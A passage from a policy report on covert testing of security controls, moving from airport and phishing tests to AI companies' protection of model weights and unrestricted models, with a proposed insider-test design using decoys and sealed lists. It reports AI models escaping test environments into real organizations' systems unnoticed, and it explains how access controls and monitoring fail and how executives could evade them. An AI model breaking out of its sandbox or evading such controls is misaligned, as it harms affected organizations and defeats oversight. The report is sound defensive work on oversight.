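Secrecy also has drawbacks, first for the people who pay for security and rely on it. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that after the 2015 airport tests, Roth told a House subcommittee that the results had not surprised TSA, whose own tests had shown similar failures. Officials had known of the problem before passengers learned of it from a leak. Members of Congress may get a classified briefing, but they can't repeat what they hear, so it is hard for them to win votes for new scanners by explaining what is wrong with the old ones. International Airport Review reported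 that one member called the briefing on the next round of tests "disturbing" and, in the same statement, reminded colleagues that its contents had to stay secret.

A second drawback of secrecy is that officials can use it to protect themselves. The process for classifying a finding is the same whether the aim is to keep it from terrorists or to avoid embarrassment, so outsiders can rarely tell the motive. Leaving the people responsible for the repair off the list of those who may see the finding is a bad sign, though.

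An agency can get much of the benefit of publishing test results without the danger. GAO's 2019 report on TSA omits detection rates and descriptions of the weaknesses, but it discloses that there were nine, how long TSA took to assign responsibility for them, and that TSA had resolved none. Those three facts brought Pekoske before a committee, but they would hardly help a bomber, who presumably assumes that airports have some weaknesses. An agency could publish each year how many weaknesses are open, how old they are, and how many repairs have passed a second test. It could also publish a detection rate once it has fixed the weakness behind it and confirmed the fix.

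Other overseers publish more than TSA does. The share of test weapons that guards at federal buildings miss is public. The NRC reports each year how many mock attacks succeeded, without naming the plants, but it will lose that simple measure when it drops the "effective" and "ineffective" labels. Neither practice is known to have helped an attacker, though evidence of that would also be secret.

### Whether failing a test teaches anyone

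When follow-up does happen, it is often training, such as the remedial course for screeners, on the assumption that people learn from a failure if someone explains it to them.

The best experiment on this idea concerns phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, the University of California San Diego's hospital system. More than 19,500 employees received ten rounds of fake phishing emails over eight months. Those who clicked were randomly given either no lesson or one of several kinds immediately, from a plain page of advice to an interactive exercise about the email that had fooled them.

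Across the trial, employees in the training groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the group without lessons. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients fell for a request to update an Outlook password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email in spring and the password email in autumn would see a large drop in failures unrelated to its training.

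A gain of 1.7 points offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose 10 percent of untrained staff and 8.3 percent of trained staff would click on a certain email. If a criminal sends it to 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 88 percent for untrained staff and 82 percent for trained staff. By the end of the trial, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one fake email.

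Part of the reason is that people ignored the lessons. In about three quarters of cases they spent a minute or less on the page, and many closed it immediately. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and were perhaps more careful to begin with. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course required of all staff failed about as often as those who had completed it long before.

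The trial measures only the effect of a lesson after a failure. Employees in the group without lessons received the same fake emails, so comparing the groups would not show whether the testing itself had made everyone warier. The lesson was also a web page that appeared in the middle of a working day, whereas airport testers follow up with screeners face to face. Screeners may well learn more from that, but no trial of similar quality has compared screeners who get this follow-up with screeners who don't.

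Evidence from other places is weaker, but it suggests that fixing the controls helps more than training people. Physical changes accompanied the FAA's door tests, and entries fell, while guards at federal buildings still do badly after years of tests. Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about email. They advised employers to focus on technical protections, such as a second login step and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site, because these still work after somebody has clicked a phishing link.

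## How AI companies' controls on model access are checked now

AI companies rely mostly on technical protections to guard their models, at least according to their public descriptions. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes on its policy page a plan to require employees to have a hardware key, a reason and a colleague's approval before handling a model's weights. Outsiders know little about how well such rules work in practice, because outside tests have mostly examined what AI models can do and rarely who can get access to them.

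### What there is to protect

Weights are the most obvious target, because a thief can run a stolen copy without the filters that the company puts around its public service. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading developers, and that there are probably many more cases the public doesn't know about. Foreign governments and rival companies have the strongest reasons to steal weights and, unlike most lone criminals, can afford the chips to run them.

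An unreleased model may be worth more to an intruder than a public one. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which is more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. A hacker who gained access to such a model could attack companies that had not prepared for it. Rivals would want to study it, and some people would just want to try it.

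Companies also keep versions of their models without the usual safety limits. Brundage and colleagues explain that testers use "helpful-only" versions to learn the worst that a model could do if its safeguards failed. Some outside testers also receive models with weaker safeguards. Mistakes with these tests can be serious. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet while working in or with outside companies' test environments, and got into three organizations' real systems. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon would have more use for an unrestricted version than for the public one, and could use it with just a login, without a copy of the weights.

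The last asset is computing power. An employee could use it to run thousands of copies of a model for a private purpose, or to secretly train a new one. Senior people are best placed to do this, and a chief executive might want to hide a project from the board or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's computing power with its declared uses, so that a large secret project would show up as computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

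### What the companies say they do

Anthropic published its plan in October 2024. Staff would work with models through tools that give no direct access to the weights. The company would monitor every important log for access to the weights and plant fake weights that an honest employee would have no reason to open. It also intended to hire outside testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including by insiders. Anthropic did not say whether its security staff would know about these tests. It called the plan non-binding but said many of the security measures were already in place.

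Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July has less detail on security than before. Anthropic promises to keep testing the filters that stop its models from helping to make chemical or biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways around them. It does not promise to test whether an employee or contractor can access a model without permission. It plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

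The strictest standard in the policy would protect against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it despite a serious flaw in its access controls.

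Anthropic tightened some controls after its models got into other organizations' systems. It reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it now monitors most internal use of its AI agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, though these may not stop an employee who deliberately tries to get around them. It has also asked outside organizations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

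OpenAI described similar measures in June 2024, including a requirement that several people approve any access to model weights. It said that an outside consultancy and an internal red team had tested the security of its research systems. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework also lists independent security audits among the safeguards for highly capable models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels for dangerous capabilities, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It does not specify how an outsider could confirm that Google meets those levels. None of these documents commits a company to a test that an overseer runs without the security staff knowing.

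Companies publish outside tests in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but these are mostly tests of the models themselves. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic cites work by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, to support its view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Outside researchers have also tested how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found gaps, as METR reported in October 2026.

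### What the law asks

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, manages the risks of using its own models internally, and uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law does not require companies to test their access controls, but a company that included covert tests in its framework would have to carry them out.

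Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives companies 72 hours to report. It doesn't require a test of access controls either, covert or otherwise.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code's security measures include outside reviews and red-teaming where the risks warrant them, but a company may use other measures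 that achieve the same goal.

The code comes close to requiring a test, but a company could comply by running one that its defenders know about. The EU is stricter with its most important banks, which must undergo test attacks on their live systems without their defenders' knowledge.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside auditors could find what a company leaves out of its framework if their audit goes deep enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

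| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Examine one system, typically for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's word | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
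| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on internal records, interviews and tests of several systems | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, basic security failures | Problems outside their sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
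| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, with several independent teams and regular unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. An AAL-1 audit can't reveal where a company's practice departs from its documents, so even a good one gives little evidence of whether access controls work. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

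Only AAL-4 includes regular unannounced inspections, and these might not be covert. In January 2026, the paper considered AAL-4 infeasible, and possible by late 2027 at the earliest if significant investment began soon.

This placement makes sense because AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is trying hard to deceive its auditors, perhaps under a treaty between rival countries. But surprise also helps catch ordinary carelessness. GAO used a fax machine and some invented companies to find out that regulators would license a business that did not exist. Sending a tester to try a contractor's login does not require the tamper-proof logs and hardware checks that make AAL-4 so difficult.

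### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, because it judged the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The organizations were to use it to secure their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The report relied on an unnamed source and on documentation Bloomberg had seen.

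SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's account. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where the model was by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps to train AI. The source supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration, and claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group used Mythos regularly but avoided hacking, reportedly to escape notice.

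Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the security executive David Lindner as saying a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. The reported leak came through an evaluation contractor instead, but a leak is still more likely when more people have access, just as a covert test is more likely to leak when more people know about it.

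Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess, because a forum member with a contractor's login did not have to get past the controls that a foreign spy without one would face.

Anthropic gave a fuller account of an incident like this in its August risk report. According to The Next Web, an outsider's tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a few people working for its data-labelling vendors had exploited a security flaw to get an API key (a code that lets software use a model) and had used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or breached its core networks.

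This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match. But Bloomberg described a group of outsiders using a contractor's credentials, while Anthropic described contractors obtaining a key, so there may have been two leaks. In both accounts, Anthropic learned of the problem from someone outside the company. Insider tests focus on how long an organization takes to detect a problem and how long it takes to respond. Anthropic took weeks to detect this one but then responded very fast.

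The case is limited evidence about monitoring because the group reportedly avoided trying to build cyberweapons, so software that looks for such attempts would have found little to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the model. The case is also weak evidence about the security of model weights, since nobody is known to have tried to copy them, and about controls on employees, whose access differs from that of contractors. California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the incident, as nobody copied weights or got hurt.

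### Eleven months with the filters off

Another, much longer failure involved the platforms where vendors' contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models to help train them. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on these platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and Anthropic admits that a would-be attacker could probably have got hired.

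A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. The airport auditors could find badges that should never have been issued because two organizations kept separate records of each worker. In this case the usual records didn't exist, so anyone looking for the problem would have had to go back to the raw conversations. A tester hired as a contractor could have found it by asking one question that the filters should have blocked.

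Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from authorized red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and another 30 chosen at random from the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring because the search covered every contractor, but the staff review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

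The gap also undermines an argument Anthropic made in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by a few employees. That comparison was fair, but it left out the possibility that Anthropic itself would give tens of thousands of contractors an unguarded model, as it began doing that month.

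Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, should have given it a chance to catch the problem. The report was meant to examine Anthropic's security controls and safeguards as well as its models, but it did not consider the contractors' platforms. Anthropic has since raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", though Anthropic did publish the change. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other unknown problems of the same kind.

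For the August report, Anthropic also used its Mythos 5 model to check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The check took 24 minutes and produced three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One was that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. The check was broad, but it was done by the company's own product. Anthropic's trustees can demand an outside review but had not done so by the time of The Next Web's article.

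The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the disclosures because many of them were voluntary. No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a company that has disclosed no such gap may not have looked for one.

### Twelve hours in October

In October 2026, AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) identifies the people behind the agents as researchers at a firm called Cathedral. The agents reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. It also said that nobody had reached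 source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Unlike the April leak, this incident gives some evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring works. The controls did not block the agents, but the company noticed some of their activity without being told and acted quickly. The incident is much weaker evidence that the weights are safe. An intruder who finds personnel files in twelve hours may not have tried to reach the weights. Unless someone tried, Anthropic's statement that nobody reached them does not show that the controls protecting them work.

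## How a covert test of access to AI models could work

Several researchers have proposed testing an AI company's security controls by trying to gain access to its protected models. None seems to have published a plan that specifies who orders the attempt, who knows about it and what counts as a failure.

### What researchers have proposed

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research organization Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, contains the closest proposal to such a test. It recommends that AI companies appoint a red team to try to "gain unauthorised access to guardrail-free models", meaning models without the usual safety limits. The team would also try to insert secret loyalties, which are hidden goals that make a model serve one person's interests, and would do all this "in a maximally realistic setting". Such a test would presumably be covert, but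 Forethought doesn't say so, and it gives the idea only a few sentences.

RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts on protecting model weights and defined five levels of security. At level 3, an elite outside team receives employee credentials to test for insider threats, and the company's security staff preferably stage suspicious approaches to see whether employees report them. Level 4 adds manual and automated attempts to copy the weights, and "occasional employee integrity testing". The staged approaches would work only if employees didn't know about them, so RAND comes nearest to a covert test of people. But RAND lists these tests among many other measures and sets no number of attempts or pass mark.

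Two papers from 2026 approach the subject through reporting and inspection. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies tell regulators in confidence how they have tested their defences against insiders, including those working with a foreign intelligence service. Companies would also report how many people have each kind of access, and how many can use model versions with weaker filters.

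Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. They consider random spot checks, where the company knows that a check will come within some period but not when. They expect these to show more ordinary conditions than scheduled visits, but the company would have to vet people and free up staff at short notice, and perhaps pause a training run. They prefer evaluators who stay permanently. Neither spot checks nor the unannounced inspections that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their highest level of assurance are covert, because staff would recognize them when the evaluators arrived.

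### A design built from other industries' tests

The following design is hypothetical. It borrows from tests of airports, banks, nuclear sites and government networks, and no AI company seems to use it. It tests only whether people in a given job can use a restricted model, or copy its weights, beyond what the job allows, and whether someone soon cuts them off if they do.

A board committee with no executives on it authorizes the programme in a letter that names the systems, the permitted methods and the limits. The vendors and cloud companies whose systems the testers will touch also sign the letter, to avoid a dispute like the one in Iowa over whose building it was. Everyone at the company knows that tests happen and roughly how often. Only four people know about a particular test: the committee's chair, a lawyer, a member of the incident team who sees alerts as they arrive, and an engineer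 who sets up the target. If each had a 2 percent chance of revealing it, about one test in thirteen would leak. The head of security is not one of the four, because the test evaluates that person's work.

Testers play three roles: a contractor, an engineer and a manager. The contractor rates a model's answers for a vendor. Both of the vendor failures that Anthropic disclosed in August involved this kind of job. The engineer is allowed to run a model but not to copy its weights. The manager can approve other people's requests and put pressure on junior staff. A professional tester can play the contractor if the vendor hires them through its normal process, which also tests the vendor's vetting. The engineer and the manager have to know the company well, so real employees play them for a few hours a month.

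The testers target a decoy instead of a real restricted model. The engineer among the trusted agents registers the decoy through the company's usual process, under a name that suggests an unreleased system. Anyone who manages to use it gets an old public model with its filters on. Its weight files have the right size and format but contain worthless numbers.

RAND's level 3 includes a similar trap. It is a fake copy of the weights, stored on a server that no employee has access to, and opening it triggers an alert. RAND reports that many experts think such traps don't work. The decoy in a covert test serves a different purpose and has to sit behind the same controls as the real models. If the security team has to set up those controls specially, it will learn about the decoy. If the decoy has weaker controls than the real models, the company's security will look worse than it is.

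The decoy files need to be the right size because some controls limit volume. In one of RAND's examples, a researcher may copy no more than one gigabyte a month from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, and fifty working together would need 20 months. The tester can request slightly more than the limit and see what happens, without copying the whole decoy.

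A covert test could target the controls that companies say they have. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's risk reports, lists approval by several people for the most sensitive assets, limits on outgoing data, hardware keys and central detection of unusual behaviour. In those reports, Anthropic claims protection only against unsophisticated insiders. Testers of ordinary skill therefore suit the claim, because an elite team that got in would only confirm a weakness that Anthropic has already admitted.

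| Control | Tester | What the tester tries to do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what a contractor may use a model for | Contractor | Use the decoy outside the assigned project | The system refuses, or a reviewer asks why |
| Removal of access when an assignment ends | Contractor | Log in to the decoy after the end date | The login fails |
| Approval by a second person | Engineer | Ask a colleague to approve access without a work reason | The colleague refuses and reports it |
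| Limits on outgoing data | Engineer | Copy more of the decoy than the limit allows | The transfer stops and an alert goes out |
| Review of access logs | Engineer | Open the decoy several times with no related task | A reviewer notices and asks |
| Rules that apply whatever someone's rank | Manager | Tell a junior colleague to skip the approval form | The colleague refuses and reports it |

As in other insider tests, the trusted agents record whether and when anything blocked or detected each attempt, and whether and when anyone responded, for example by cutting off the tester's access. The tester succeeds if they reach the decoy and keep their access for longer than a limit the committee set in advance, perhaps an hour for weights and a day for use of the model.

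If an attempt is blocked but nobody detects it, the insider can try again. If each try had an 8 percent chance of working, the insider would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in nine tries.

### What 36 attempts a year can show

Six attempts on each of the six controls make 36 a year, or three a month. If every attempt fails, the testers' true success rate is no more than about 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If one succeeds, that limit rises to about 12.5 percent. If a company's controls fail one time in ten, 36 attempts would have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success.

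The 8 percent describes the whole mixture of roles and controls, and the limits for its parts are much looser.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the testers' success rate |
|---|---|
| All 36 in a year | 8% |
| 18 by engineers | 15% |
| 12 by contractors | 22% |
| 6 on one control | 39% |
| 3 in one month | 63% |

If one control fails one time in five and the others always hold, the six attempts on the weak one have a 26 percent chance of missing the problem. To bring the limit for every control below 5 percent, the company would need 354 attempts a year, almost one a day. That many staged thefts would probably make staff more watchful than usual.

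Software could make some of the attempts. A program could try to copy the decoy 299 times overnight, but that many identical requests to the same rule may provide no more evidence than one. Automated attempts are more useful for quickly detecting that a rule has stopped working. If software tests the logins, usage limits and data limits, the 36 human attempts can go to approval, log review and rank, where the result depends on people. Each of these then gets twelve attempts, and passing all twelve would put an upper limit of 22 percent on its failure rate.

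The committee draws the dates at random and writes down beforehand how it expects each attempt to go. It also pays a skilled outside team, of the kind RAND describes, to do a separate search, and gives it a few weeks and full information. That team reports the routes it finds, but its attempts don't count toward the 36.

### What could go wrong

The most obvious risk is damage to live systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that attacking a company's working monitors could set off false alerts or disrupt real work, and they suggest tagging the evaluators' traffic so that the company can filter the alerts out. In a covert test, the tag would reveal the test to anyone who saw it. The trusted agent on the incident team can instead keep a sealed list of the testers' accounts and times and check alarms against it. The testers may not open anything that holds customers' data. Some risk remains, because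 a fault that lets a tester reach the decoy may also let them reach something real. If that happens, they have to stop and report it. Defenders might also respond by shutting down an expensive training run. The trusted agent has to step in first, and the defenders still get credit for responding to the attempt.

Some employees will resent being lied to by a colleague. RAND recommends telling staff that the company monitors access to the weights, partly as a deterrent, and the company can also tell them that it runs covert tests. It can report results for each control without naming employees, discipline nobody for being fooled, and forbid testers to exploit friendships or money troubles. Testers must also stay away from the confidential channels for whistleblowers. Forethought treats these as a failsafe for when other kinds of transparency fail, and an employee who suspects that a tester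 will read the message may not send it. Even with these rules, morale will probably suffer a little. The tests still seem worthwhile at a company whose models could do great harm if stolen, but less so at a small company whose models are no better than the free ones.

A company's lawyers will worry about the written results as much as the break-ins. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them with evaluators. A finding that contractors got in eight times would badly hurt the company in a lawsuit after a real leak. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, provided the testers follow established practice. Until governments do, a company's best protection is probably proof that it fixed each fault quickly. Employment and privacy law may also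 restrict some of the scenarios, so the lawyer among the trusted agents has to approve each one.

Testers who learn how to get past the controls may become a danger themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with auditors, since more technical access improves their evidence but increases the security risk. The paper suggests time limits, monitored sessions and isolated rooms for the most sensitive material. Most of the 36 attempts need fewer precautions. The contractor gets a contractor's account that expires after the attempt, and no tester sees the full results. If a real thief claims to be a tester, the claim can be checked against the sealed list.

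Staff will also learn what a test looks like, as airport screeners did from the bag. After each attempt, the trusted agents can ask the people involved whether they suspected a test. If staff recognized half of the attempts, only 18 would count, and the limit would rise from 8 to 15 percent. The committee should decide before testing begins which kinds of attempts to discard, as TSA's Office of Inspection does. New decoys and testers from outside the company make tests harder to recognize.

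Rapid change is harder to deal with. Charnock and colleagues observe that companies' monitoring changes continuously, and Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days. If a control changes every month, only that month's attempts test the current version, and even if none of three attempts finds a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 63 percent. However, Gomez and colleagues judge that access controls and logging change more slowly than the models. The tests can also check whether protections survive a change, which matters because one wrong setting left Anthropic's filters off on its vendors' platforms for eleven months. The committee could reserve a third of the attempts for the weeks after a new model or platform arrives.

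Finally, real attackers may use AI agents to try an attack thousands of times. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a thousand tries, so detection matters more than the blocking rate against such attackers. AI agents are also insiders of a sort. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on those tests, so they didn't catch the models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* asks companies to report penetration tests carried out with the model itself, using the level of access it has in practice. An agent with an engineer's permissions and instructions to obtain the decoy could therefore play a fourth role. People would have to watch it closely,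 since Anthropic's models have already got into real organizations' systems during tests.

### When the suspect runs the company

None of this would catch a senior executive. Forethought considers executives the most significant insider threat because they may already have permission to access an unrestricted model or be able to demand it.

A chief executive who wanted private use of such a model, and who had authorized the tests, would know when the testers were active and could leave out the relevant system or cancel the programme. They could also tell an engineer who noticed something odd that it was only a test. If the committee holds the sealed list, an engineer who knows whom to ask can check that claim.

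Attempts by other people are weak evidence of the executive's chances. A colleague can refuse an engineer who asks for access without a reason, but a chief executive can take the same request to the colleague's manager, change the rule, declare an emergency or give the approval job to someone more obliging. Thirty-six failed attempts by ordinary staff put no limit on the executive's chance of success, because none of them tested those powers.

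If junior staff skip the form for the manager, they would almost certainly skip it for the chief executive too. But a refusal doesn't show whether they would also refuse the chief executive.

To find out, the chief executive could agree with the committee to ask for the decoy outside the normal process at some point in the year, without telling the staff. The test would show whether the people around the chief executive would refuse and whether word of the request would reach the board, though it would not measure the chief executive's honesty. Four refusals in a year would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 53 percent. A real misuser would also have a more convincing story, and perhaps years of favours to call in. The test would put junior employees in a nasty position, so the committee would have to promise all staff in advance, in writing, that nobody will suffer for refusing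 an executive.

A less confrontational test checks the people who read the logs. A trusted agent opens the decoy with a spare credential that the logs show as an executive's, then waits to see whether a reviewer notices and whom the reviewer tells. It would be a serious finding if the report went to the executive's own office before the committee. All the executives consent at the start of the year, so none of them has to be told the date or whose name will appear. The trusted agents have to clear the executive's name before a rumour spreads. They should not add a false line to the logs, because if they can edit the logs, an executive may be able to too.

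Auditors can find other weaknesses without deceiving anyone. At RAND's level 3, making an authorized copy of the full weights requires approval by several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and no more than 20 people can make one. This works if the approvers are independent of each other. An auditor can list everyone with the power to hire, dismiss or overrule each approver. If one person has such power over all the approvers, that person effectively needs only their own consent. The auditor can do the same for whoever can switch off the logging. As with the airport badges, records, including those on the use of computing power, may reveal more than a tester could.

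Forethought concedes that someone trying to seize power could remove some of the protections it recommends. It still expects these protections to help, partly because many people would misuse a model only if it were easy. It also argues that some protections are hard for one person to remove once other powerful people rely on them. A testing programme is easier to cancel than most protections, since few people would notice that it had stopped. The committee can make cancellation harder to hide by publishing the number of attempts each year, so that people would ask why a figure was missing.

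### Who should order the tests

| Authorizer | Main advantage | Main weakness when executives are the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Can order a test of anyone in the company | Relies on executives for much of its information |
| Internal audit | Knows the systems and works inside the company's security | Its staff are employees |
| Regulator | Executives can't cancel its tests | Needs legal powers, technical staff and a safe place for the results |
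| Outside auditor | Its staff don't work for the executives | The company usually chooses it and pays it |

An internal audit unit checks whether a company's controls and oversight work, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI companies should have one. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that their handling of serious risks is adequate, but lets them decide who.

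Internal auditors know how the company works, can follow a repair over months and don't have to take sensitive data off the premises. They would be good at running the 36 attempts because they could place a tester without attracting attention. They could also check whether people follow written procedures. Gomez and colleagues recall that before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known flaws unpatched.

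Outsiders may see an internal team as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is usually an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The mix can change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. But a chief auditor is still an employee, and they cite research on how hard it is to keep auditors independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An internal auditor could test executives only if the board committee alone decided the auditor's pay, budget and dismissal.

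Outside auditors avoid that problem, but the management that signs their contract can decline to renew it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and from the third level up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. Evaluators who work at the company all year would be better placed to run covert tests, because nobody would wonder why they were there. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised evaluators access like an employee's. However, an executive test would examine the same people who made these promises, and they could withdraw them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who stay for a long time may lose their independence, and suggest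 that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

A regulator is in the strongest position to run such a test, as GAO's fake companies and the EU's tests of banks show. The law on AI is moving slowly in that direction. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with it, but the company still picks the auditor. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". Another RAND report sketches four ways to enforce AI security: government standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that approves developers for federal use, certification by an industry group, and self-regulation with government help.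 Only the first would clearly let officials test a company that wanted neither federal customers nor a certificate.

Giving a regulator sole control would also be risky. It would hold a list of every company's weaknesses, and TSA's email to 388 people shows how fast an agency can spread a secret. The problem may also be the regulator's superiors, whom it could not test. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state brings all advanced AI development under a new agency, gains exclusive access to its models and uses them to escape every check on his power.

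The board committee and internal audit, with some outside testers, can probably run the tests of ordinary employees. For tests of executives, it would be safer to split the authority. The committee would order the tests, outsiders would carry them out, and a regulator would hold a second copy of the sealed list and receive the results at the same time as the committee. An executive who wanted to hide a failure would then have to win over both the committee and the regulator. None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires this arrangement, so for now executives would have to agree to it voluntarily.
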